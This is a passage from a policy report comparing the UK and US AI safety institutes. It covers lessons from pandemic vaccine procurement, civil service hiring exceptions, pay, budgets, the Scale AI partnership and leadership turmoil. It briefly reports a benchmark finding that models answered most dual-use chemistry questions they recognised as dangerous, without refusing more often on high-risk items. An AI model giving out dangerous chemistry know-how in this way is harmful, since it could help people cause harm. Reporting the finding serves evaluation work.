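Production was harder to speed up. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply the government by the end of March. Materials that had taken a week or less to reach one factory before the pandemic now took 4 to 12 weeks. Experienced manufacturing managers were also hard to find. Output then rose quickly, and by 27 March the government had distributed about 180 million doses.

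### What Pfizer's order did not buy

Pfizer accepted an advance order but no federal money to develop its vaccine. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, and to pay only if the vaccine won approval and Pfizer delivered the doses.

The other five companies took development money and agreed to let federal officials into their factories to watch production and look for problems. Officials told GAO that they had no such insight into Pfizer's work (*Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation*, 2021). Pfizer could take the order without this supervision because it could pay for its own research.

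A government can therefore buy a great deal from a company and still learn little about how the company works. Like Pfizer, the leading AI companies can raise money elsewhere. A government that wanted to use its orders to gain access to their models would have to make access a condition of the contract and offer an order valuable enough for the company to accept.

### Emergent BioSolutions

The government had access to Emergent BioSolutions' factory in Baltimore, and it knew about serious problems there before it signed the main contract. The most detailed account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

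In April 2020 health officials found "substantial evidence" that Emergent's factory did not meet manufacturing standards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, inspected it the same month and found poorly trained staff and weak protection against contamination. The health department still awarded Emergent $628 million on 24 May, mostly to reserve space for making the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines.

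In June, both vaccine companies and Operation Warp Speed's manufacturing adviser gave more warnings. In July, the government paid to reserve more space, and Emergent began commercial production before it had fixed all the problems.

In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that a batch of its vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's. The previous month, according to a consultant working for Emergent, employees had removed labels marking a possible quality problem from two containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the factory. They put the labels back that evening.

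By August 2022 the number of wasted doses had reached 525 million, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The FDA cleared about 180 million other doses from the factory for release. Emergent received $330 million before the health department ended the contract in November 2021.

The contract gave Emergent little financial reason to put quality first. The government owed about $27 million a month in reservation fees even if the factory made nothing, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). The health department had awarded the money through an order under an existing contract, not through one of the seven vaccine agreements exempt from the usual rules, so the failure is poor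 evidence against other transaction agreements.

Officials may have felt they had little choice, because other manufacturers were already using most of the world's vaccine factories. But not everyone who needed the warnings received them. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official whose office awarded the contract, told investigators that nobody had informed him of the April findings. Emergent had paid Kadlec at least $360,000 as a consultant before he joined the government. The payments created a conflict of interest, though this does not prove that they influenced the award.

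The investigators were Democrats examining a contract from the Trump administration, so they had a political reason to stress the administration's mistakes. But they relied largely on internal emails, inspection records and briefings from the companies and the FDA. Their figures also show that the problems continued under President Biden. About 225 million of the wasted doses came from production after the factory restarted in August 2021 without objection from the FDA.

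An AI safety institute's warnings could also fail to reach the right people, and the institute would lack the FDA's legal power to keep a faulty product off the market.

### What produced the vaccines so quickly

Scholars disagree about how much of the speed came from purchase guarantees, how much from the programme's organisation, and how much from decades of earlier public research.

The argument for purchase guarantees is that a company has good reason to wait for trial results before building a factory, because it loses its investment if the vaccine fails. Society loses far more from the delay than the company does, so it makes sense for the government to take on the risk. This argument explains early mass production better than it explains the invention of the vaccines. Pfizer had been working on its vaccine for months before it signed its deal with the US government.

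Those who credit the organisation can point to specific problems that officials solved, for example by finding extra factory space or getting scarce materials delivered. But most of the evidence comes from people who took part, and nobody knows how quickly the companies would have solved these problems themselves.

All six companies told GAO that previous work on the same type of vaccine had helped them, and Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had already used its technology for an Ebola vaccine. Without such work, probably no amount of money could have produced a vaccine within a year. But scientists in many countries could draw on this research, so it does not explain why some governments got their doses sooner than others.

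Pfizer and Moderna both used mRNA and finished a week apart, although only Moderna took federal development money. Pfizer was evidently rich enough not to need that money, but it may have helped the much smaller Moderna keep up. Sanofi had a $1.8 billion agreement, help from the same officials and a technology it already used in a flu vaccine, but it was still only starting a mid-stage trial in February 2021. Money and organisation could therefore speed up a promising vaccine, but could not make every vaccine fast. Six companies are too few to separate the causes further.

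### Differences from the British programme

The United States and Britain both gave an industry expert a leading role and bought several types of vaccine early. The United States also put a general in charge of operations and made distribution part of the programme, whereas Britain's taskforce left vaccination to the health service. Even so, some of the people GAO interviewed said that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. Military logistics could get vaccines to a state, but did not necessarily solve the problems of clinics that had to plan appointments.

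To speed up approval, Britain relied on its panel of four ministers, while the Pentagon delegated decisions to less senior officials and told Congress afterwards. The British method kept decisions under more senior scrutiny, but Britain's deals were much smaller, so a panel of ministers might not have coped with the American workload.

The American case also shows how much flexible contracting depends on experienced staff. The health department could use other transaction agreements for advanced research and development but not for production, and the pandemic overwhelmed its contracting office. The department therefore relied on the army's legal authority and contracting staff for most of the large vaccine agreements. An AI safety institute with new purchasing powers would also need people who knew how to use them, or a partner willing to lend such staff.

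The partnership dissolved at the end of 2021, and the health department took over its work. GAO found that the department had identified gaps in its workforce but had no strategy for filling them.

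## Hiring, budgets and purchasing at AI safety institutes

AISI competes with AI companies for staff, but as part of a government department it has to follow civil service recruitment rules. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees those rules, has described how it relaxed them for AISI. CAISI's main difficulty has been money. There is much less information about how either institute buys computing power and outside help.

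### Open competition and its exceptions

British civil servants normally have to win their posts on merit through fair and open competition. This makes it harder for ministers and officials to give jobs to friends, and gives outsiders a chance to apply. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it or if it is part of a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories of exempt appointment, including secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, and the temporary appointments that AISI uses.

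Departments can make most temporary appointments themselves, usually for up to two years. But they need the Civil Service Commission's permission in advance to appoint anyone at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, or in a lower grade with a salary that reaches that band's minimum (Civil Service Commission, 2024). They also need permission to extend such an appointment. The salary rule matters to AISI because AISI pays some of its engineers as much as other departments pay senior managers. Without a special arrangement, the Commission would have to consider each of these engineers separately.

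Exceptions are fairly uncommon. In 2024–25, departments appointed 4,498 people by exception and 56,194 through open competition, according to the Civil Service Commission. Exceptions can be controversial. In 2024, after public interest in several recent appointments, the Commission reviewed their use. It found that departments had made fewer exceptions than usual that July and August, and it was largely satisfied with their procedures. When asked about its own appointments in the same period, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, said in its *Response* that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute.

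### Class approvals

AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the specialists AISI wanted were used to starting work within about a week of applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that AISI had to grow quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

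The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let a department get approval for several exceptional appointments of a particular kind before it knows whom it will appoint. The department doesn't have to return to the Commission for each person, as long as it keeps to the agreed conditions. For AISI, these conditions covered the type of role and the method of recruitment, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews.

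AISI also has to report its appointments regularly. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments, monitored how AISI used them, and then raised the limit. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission publishes the names, job titles and contract lengths of the more senior or better-paid appointees every six months. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) has 33 entries for April to September 2025, 15 of them for AISI. These include the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer, as well as several software and research engineers. All 15 appointments were for 24 months. The other 18 entries, from four programmes and departments, were all secondments, so AISI was the only body on the list using these approvals to hire people directly.

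The list also covers "bulk approvals", which apply to groups of people the department has already named, and does not distinguish them from other approvals. It leaves out anyone whose name the government keeps confidential, so AISI may have appointed more than 15. Even 15 is a large number for a body that, according to DSIT's annual report and accounts (2026), had just over 100 technical staff by 2026.

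The Commission and AISI both consider the pilot a success, but they designed it together, and the Commission gives no figures for how long AISI now takes to hire someone or how many candidates accept its offers. AISI grew quickly while it had class approvals, but it also had unusual pay and early access to new models, so the approvals may have been only part of the reason.

Extending these appointments may be harder than making them. Most of the 15 contracts should end during 2027, and AISI will need permission to extend them. Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reports that common breaches across government included extending exceptional appointments, or making highly paid ones, without the required approval. AISI could instead hold open competitions for the posts, but it might then lose people it had spent two years training. One of the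 ten exceptions allows departments to make suitable temporary staff permanent, so AISI could keep them if the Commission agreed.

### One recruit, two routes

If an engineer moved from an AI company to AISI to test models for the government, her salary would be high enough to need the Commission's approval.

Under the ordinary route, AISI writes a list of criteria and advertises the job. Anna sends a CV and a statement explaining how she meets the criteria. Officials compare the applications, often without seeing the candidates' names, and invite the best applicants to a panel interview. Anna gets an offer if she comes first and may go on a reserve list if she comes second.

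The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, a 2026 job advertisement, gives an idea of how long hiring can take. The candidate information pack was dated 3 June, and the department planned an online session a week later for people still deciding whether to apply. The remaining stages were a written application, an informal discussion, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview. A company would also take more than a week to fill such a senior job, but a candidate might well have accepted another offer by the time an ordinary competition reached the interview stage.

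Under a class approval, AISI already has permission to fill this type of job. It can contact Anna directly, or she can respond to an open call for expressions of interest. After several technical and behavioural interviews, AISI can make her an offer once it is satisfied, without waiting to compare her with a full field of applicants. AISI then reports the appointment, and Anna's name appears on the Commission's list a few months later.

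Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that hiding candidates' names and using standard interview panels can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent (GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). This is a reasonable complaint, because the best evidence of someone's ability in this field may be a well-known paper or piece of software. But anonymous applications are useful because the field is small enough that interviewers will often know the candidates. AISI's technical interviews partly address the risk of favouritism, because candidates who know the interviewer still have to solve the problems set.

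On either route, Anna needs a criminal record check and basic clearance before she starts, and AISI strongly prefers people who could pass a more thorough counter-terrorism check. Wallich said that clearance can be slow and can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified meetings. If Anna had recently moved from California, a class approval could speed up her hiring but would not give her access to those meetings.

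### What the institutes pay

Most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) offers to technical staff are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", which are £74,605 and £70,395 at the highest level. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of the base, about £21,600 at that level, into the employee's pension. The allowance nearly doubles the salary of the highest-paid specialists but does not increase their pension contributions.

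Senior leaders can earn more. AISI advertised the post of Chief Research Officer, who will lead the institute alongside its director, at £230,000 to £240,000, plus a pension contribution of at least £66,631. The salary is very high for a British official but well below what ARIA pays its chief executive.

Some AISI staff could earn far more at AI companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reported that many had given up "multimillion-dollar" pay packages. AISI's £145,000 ceiling is worth about $195,000, so someone who turned down $2 million a year would earn about a tenth of that. The typical gap is probably smaller, because not every engineer at an AI company earns millions, and a package may include shares that take years to pay out.

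The experiments on public sector pay found that a better salary can attract better applicants, but AISI can't come close to matching offers like these. It offers recruits other advantages, such as early access to several companies' models, freedom from commercial pressure and opportunities to publish. The leader of its red team, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. The New York Times article called such service a "tour of duty". These accounts, like those from ARPA-E's directors, come only from people who took the job.

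CAISI can offer roughly the same pay as AISI. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly AISI's ceiling. NIST can also pay leading researchers more through special senior posts. Low salaries are therefore unlikely to explain why CAISI has remained much smaller than AISI.

### Moving between institutes and companies

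Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, for example, led the governance team at OpenAI, according to the institute.

This experience is valuable partly because companies don't tell AISI how they train their best models. Someone who has helped train one can make better guesses about its weaknesses and can tell when a company's explanation of a test result is implausible. Former employees also know whom to call when a test goes wrong, though they may still owe their old companies confidentiality and so be unable to tell AISI everything they know.

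The disadvantage is that AISI's testers, like DARPA's managers, may go easy on a past or future employer. AISI's short contracts add to this risk because staff have to think about their next job soon after they arrive. Someone who has seen several companies' unreleased models could also be a very useful recruit for any one of them.

Ian Hogarth dealt with a more direct conflict of interest by selling his shares in Anthropic after he joined the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by mid-2026. Hogarth called the choice "expensive". Selling the shares removed his financial stake in the company's success, but a government that asked every recruit to make the same sacrifice would lose many of them.

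AISI has found major weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. This is some evidence that AISI isn't lenient, though it cannot show whether AISI was equally tough on each company. AISI could also keep new staff away from their former employers' models for a year or two, but in a team of about 100, this might exclude the people who understand a model best.

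The Commission's list shows when people join AISI but not when they leave, so it doesn't show turnover. If everyone in a team of 100 stayed for exactly two years, the team would lose 50 people a year. AISI's rate should be lower, because some staff can stay longer and not everyone is on a two-year contract. The Associated Press report published by ABC News mentioned departures from CAISI but didn't give a number.

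Not everyone who leaves AISI joins an AI company. Wallich, an adviser, left for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, where he runs a fellowship that helps AI safety researchers start their careers. AISI may eventually recruit some of the people he trains.

### Two very different budgets

The Associated Press reported that CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which is consistent with official British figures. DSIT has set aside £240 million for AISI in its research budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million, or about $80 million, a year.

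AISI's actual spending in 2025–26 is harder to find, because DSIT's chart of the year's expenditure does not list the institute separately.

The gap will probably grow soon. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spends this over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year, about 12 times CAISI's $10 million.

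CAISI has had slightly more than that figure. IFP put its funding at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The President's 2027 budget request proposed $27 million.

IFP estimated that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computers or outside research. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. Better recruitment rules seem to have helped AISI, but they would help CAISI less because it could not afford another 60 people, however quickly it could appoint them.

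### Computing power and outside research

Both institutes need computers to run models thousands of times and try different ways of getting past the models' safeguards. AISI promises recruits "ample compute", but a job advertisement is poor evidence of how much it has or how long staff wait for it. AISI is part of DSIT, an ordinary department without the procurement exemption that Parliament gave ARIA, so it presumably has to follow the normal rules. CAISI is part of NIST, so the usual federal purchasing rules should apply to most of what it buys.

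It is hard to say whether these rules have held either institute back. In the Punjab experiment, freedom from prior approval saved the most money where approvals were slow, but there are no equivalent figures for how long AISI or CAISI waits to buy computing power. The case for giving them special purchasing powers is therefore much weaker than the case for AISI's hiring exemptions, since the Commission at least identified a hiring delay that was likely to put candidates off.

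Grants are a simpler way for AISI to pay for outside research. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, an average of about £450,000 each. Universities can employ researchers AISI could not hire itself, including people who don't want to move to Britain or work for its government.

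Governments can also accept computing power from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is putting in £100 million. This seems reasonable for a lab that uses AI to detect biological threats. It would be riskier for AISI, because a company that supplied most of its computing power could punish the institute for an unwelcome test result by cutting off the supply.

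### CAISI's work with Scale AI

CAISI has found a cheaper way to get outside help. In February 2025 it announced a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. These agreements let a government laboratory and a company do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but does not pay the company, so the arrangement suits a body that has expertise but a small budget.

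The first result, DualChem, came out in October 2026. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or dangerous uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). For example, explaining how to make a substance could help someone develop a useful material or a harmful one. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

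Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. The best models scored about 67 per cent. Models answered most of the questions that they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit.

In the partnership, the government chose to study chemistry and Scale supplied the people to build the test. This sensible division of work gave CAISI a test it might have struggled to produce alone, without letting the company decide which risks mattered. DARPA similarly takes its problems from the armed forces and looks to industry for solutions.

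But the test took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership, which is a long time in AI. CAISI also depends on Scale's interest in continuing. Scale builds tests for private companies as well as governments, so the work is good advertising. Its head of policy said the company could easily produce more tests in other subjects. A company is less likely to volunteer for work that would annoy its customers or that only a government would need.

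Outside partners also make tests harder to keep secret, since each one adds people who know the questions. The same Scale executive argued that governments need tests that are new to the models, because models can learn the answers to widely shared ones. CAISI will therefore still need its own staff for its most sensitive tests.

### The Institute for Progress's plan for CAISI

IFP wants Congress and the Trump administration to give CAISI much more money. It listed the centre's tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, then estimated the staff each would need. By its estimate, a "limited" CAISI that could run basic tests and set basic standards would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one that could carry out every task would cost $84 million.

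The larger figure is close to AISI's average budget before the extra £120 million, so it is not extravagant. IFP also consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with AISI's. But it used one salary for every job, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

The estimate for building tests may also be too low. IFP expects many tests to last for years without major changes, so CAISI can move engineers to other work. This seems optimistic because models improve quickly and can learn the answers to old tests. CAISI would probably need to keep a large team writing new ones. IFP's allowance for computing power is also modest, at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or nearly $6 million of the $84 million.

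IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the total government budget. This comparison is a weak argument for a larger CAISI, because a model costs about the same to test in either country. The $84 million estimate is more useful because it is based on the work CAISI has to do.

The money may be easiest to find in NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. IFP says that NIST's leaders can redirect about 70 per cent of it. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of that flexible money, so other NIST laboratories would have to make noticeable cuts. Congress could avoid these cuts by appropriating more money. Until then, IFP suggests that other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff, but doubts that this would be enough for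 even a limited CAISI.

IFP also supports a proposed NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could take donations from industry and philanthropists for projects such as fellowships. The foundation would be useful for training, but CAISI should be wary of relying on it for testing, because AI companies would be obvious donors and CAISI would then be testing its own funders' products.

CAISI might not be able to use more money well. A body that tripled its staff in a year would need experienced managers and people who could judge technical applicants. AISI built its team over almost three years with strong support from its department. The 2027 request of $27 million would be a good first step even for those who want CAISI's budget to reach $84 million eventually.

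### Hiring experts in a crisis

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) examines how the American government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks if, for example, someone stole a powerful model or used one to attack critical infrastructure. Even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months.

Each existing way for agencies to bring in outside experts has a drawback. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many of the experts work. Agencies can appoint people from companies as consultants, but consultants cannot do work that regular employees do. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but provide no way to share the cost of an expensive specialist.

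Security clearance can take longer than the hiring itself. Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take over a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens, so they cannot get clearance. Conflict-of-interest rules may also require experts to sell their shares in AI companies, which is a heavy requirement for a six-week government job.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose and vet experts in advance, train them together, and call them up in an emergency with job protection similar to that of military reservists. Like class approvals, the corps would make the slow decisions early, but it would also complete security checks before anyone was needed.

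The plan would work less well in a crisis that began at an AI company. The company would want to keep its experts, and rivals might worry about their own systems. A reservist from the company might know the most about what had gone wrong but also have a strong interest in protecting its reputation. The government would therefore want plenty of reservists from universities and non-profits, even if they knew less about the newest models.

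LawAI also suggests adding emergency clauses to existing contracts and paying some experts a retainer to stay available. This would be quicker to set up than a reserve corps and would avoid some hiring rules. New contracts with several suppliers can take a long time to arrange, so agencies would have to negotiate them before an emergency.

LawAI prefers temporary experts partly because it says hundreds of permanent specialists on company-level salaries would cost too much. That is true if the government has to match company pay, since 300 people at $2 million each would cost $600 million a year. But AISI has recruited a large team without matching company pay, and at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, 300 specialists would cost about $105 million. CAISI could use permanent staff every day, and they would be best placed to brief and direct the reservists in a crisis.

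## Leadership and political position of the British and American institutes

AISI and CAISI began in the same month with similar tasks, and they sometimes test a model together. Yet by late 2026 AISI was growing while CAISI had no permanent director. Two cases aren't enough to establish why, because the difference could be due to leadership, budget, parent department or political system. Comparing them can still weaken some explanations. If both institutes changed directors often and only one suffered, the changes are probably not the main cause. The order of events can also rule out some explanations, since a resignation can't have caused a decision made before it.

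### AISI's chair and directors

Ian Hogarth has provided much of AISI's continuity. He chaired the taskforce that preceded it in 2023 and was still the institute's chair in May 2026. The directors have changed more often. Oliver Ilott held the post in 2024. The next was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By the end of November 2026, AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

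By June 2026 Ilott was the department's director general for emerging technology and AI, and he was briefing candidates for his old job. AISI therefore had a senior official above it who knew its work first-hand.

That month AISI advertised for two "equal co-leaders" to run an organisation of about 200 people. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* assigned science and technical capability to a Chief Research Officer, and policy, national security and operations to the director. The director would also advise ministers and negotiate with other governments and the AI companies. Candidates for director did not need to be AI experts if they could show that they learned quickly.

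This is a sensible response to a shortage of people who can both judge an experiment and run part of a government department. The Vaccine Taskforce had a similar division, with Kate Bingham setting the strategy and civil servants making the deals. But the arrangement leaves open what happens when the two leaders disagree, for example if the Chief Research Officer wants to publish a finding and the director fears it will damage relations with a company. The two have equal authority, but the director's salary range stops at £162,500, while the Chief Research Officer's starts at £230,000. De Zoete and Burnikell's shared title suggests that AISI got two leaders, though not necessarily with the division of work it had advertised.

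### Hogarth's stake in Anthropic

Hogarth invested early in Anthropic but later sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. He told the New York Times, in the article The Star republished, that he had a mortgage and that "it wasn't a trivial decision at all".

The Vaccine Taskforce dealt with most of its advisers' interests by recording them in a register and leaving purchasing decisions to ministers. That would have worked badly for Hogarth, because there are so few leading AI companies that a chair who stayed out of every discussion of Anthropic would have missed much of the institute's business. Selling his stake was a cleaner solution, though it could not remove every tie, since a technology investor may still have friends at a company or shares in its suppliers and competitors.

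### AISI and three Prime Ministers

The institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak's taskforce reported directly to him, as Bingham had to Boris Johnson. AISI has a more ordinary position as part of DSIT, and its formal route to the Prime Minister runs through the department's senior officials and ministers.

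For a time the institute also had an informal route to the Prime Minister, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also his adviser on AI, first under Keir Starmer and then under Burnham. This meant it didn't have to wait for a submission to pass through several offices. But the route depended on Leung personally. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and the government promised to appoint a new adviser to Burnham. Unless that person also comes from AISI, the institute will have lost some of its influence in Downing Street.

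Leung's two jobs could also conflict. When she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her both for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. A Prime Minister's adviser may want AI companies to invest in Britain, while a tester may have to tell the same companies that their safeguards don't work. There is no sign that this affected AISI's results, but a register of shareholdings would not reveal this kind of conflict.

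Ministers can also redirect AISI without asking Parliament, as they did when they changed its name in February 2025. In Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), the interim director welcomed this as a "clearer, more focused remit", though a director inside the department could hardly have objected in public. AISI lacks the separate legal status that protects ARIA, so its freedom depends on ministers continuing to value it. They have done so thus far, through a change of governing party and then a change of Prime Minister.

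### CAISI's directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that she left and NIST laid off 73 people before the institute was renamed that June, although it is unclear how many of the 73 worked for the institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, he said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute's tests were voluntary, but it made clear that he associated the institute with the previous government.

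In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), sources told the Daily Signal that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked someone else. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

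If Transformer's report is right, the two governments treated connections with Anthropic very differently. Britain let a shareholder chair its institute once he had sold his shares, while the United States rejected a former employee, who had no similar way to remove the connection. Experts at any company that has quarrelled with the administration now have a reason to hesitate before applying to CAISI.

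Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had much more experience of government. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been acting director of ARPA-E. He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In its April statement to the Daily Signal, the department had presented Fall as the scientific leader CAISI needed and had not mentioned that the appointment was temporary. In a letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had ousted him. Neither the department nor Fall has confirmed that he was ousted.

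Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. AISI also had an interim director, Beaumont, for much of the year, but Beaumont did not have to run a national measurement laboratory at the same time.

### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, the pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House.

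The order assigned other agencies work similar to CAISI's. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing.

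There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. AISI keeps much of its research private for similar reasons. But politicians from both parties criticised the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June that public results help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had also stopped publishing tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, a task the administration's own AI plan had given it.

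The halt was not total. On 23 July the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with American models in a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The assessment does not cover propaganda. CAISI could evidently still publish at least some findings that compared a Chinese model unfavourably with American ones, but one assessment is not enough to establish that only such findings could be published.

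### Reporting to the White House

Cairncross's influence over CAISI may have started before the halt. In October, Reuters cited a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official told The Information that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men, and blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

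The Information had described a planned move, but in November the Associated Press, in the article published by ABC News, described an arrangement already in place. Two former government officials said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Neither outlet named its sources, but The Information relied partly on a serving White House official and the Associated Press on former officials, so their broad agreement is reasonably good evidence that control was shifting away from Commerce.

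Supporters of the change think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The centre needed the attention. Earlier in 2026 the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after an argument among the President's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer reported that Fall was briefed on what the technology could do, but CAISI's tests seemed to have little influence on the decision. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV. Cairncross took part in the discussions about Mythos, so a CAISI official who reported to him might at least be able to bring test results into such discussions.

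White House support, however, comes from several officials who may disagree. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and in October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating AI policy. An office attached to one official could lose its influence when that official loses a dispute.

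Closeness to the executive is also less likely to secure funding in Washington than in London. A British government with a majority can usually count on Parliament to approve its spending, but Congress sets CAISI's budget. Transformer reported that members of the House science committee wanted to authorise far more for the centre in a bill this summer, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. The President can ask Congress for more, but Kratsios and Cairncross cannot provide it.

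Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Even if it never did, CAISI could lose credibility. Suppose CAISI found a dangerous weakness in an Anthropic model while its officials reported to a White House in dispute with Anthropic. The company could plausibly call even a sound test political. A favourable result for one of the administration's allies would raise the same suspicion. This matters more for CAISI than for a regulator, because CAISI cannot compel companies to do anything and so depends on people believing its results.

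Breznitz and Ornston argue, based on cases such as Finland's Sitra, that neglected agencies have more freedom. CAISI's experience gives little reason to expect the same for it, because politicians noticed it once its subject became important, despite its small budget and low prestige.

### Proposals for a stronger centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* aims to give CAISI access to the President without making it depend on the President's staff. A fellow at the Federation, a Washington think tank, wrote the memo in about mid-2025. The enlarged centre, "CAISI+", would stay in the Commerce Department. A law would make its director the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security decisions. The director could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence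 briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees.

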